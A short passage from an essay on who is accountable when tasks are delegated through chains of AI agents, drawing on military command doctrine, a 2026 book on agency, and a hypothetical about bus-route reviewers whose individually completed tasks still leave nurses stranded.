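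The clearest difference is in responsibility. Under the Australian doctrine that Hepworth and colleagues use, a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability. A government can dismiss or court-martial an officer, but neither threat works on a program, so a person has to answer for what it does. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, points out that in a chain of delegation, whoever assigns a subtask may not be the person the work is ultimately for. He argues that an agent acting for someone must remain answerable to that person. His theory describes how people should arrange such systems, but it doesn't settle who is responsible when an agent three steps down the chain gets something wrong.

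The example of the two bus reviewers shows why a headquarters or a council should settle this before it divides the work. If both reviewers were agents, each could produce a record justifying its decision, and the official who assigned the routes could show that she had checked every one. The nurses could still be left without a way home, even though everyone had done their assigned task, because getting the nurses home was not part of anyone's task.
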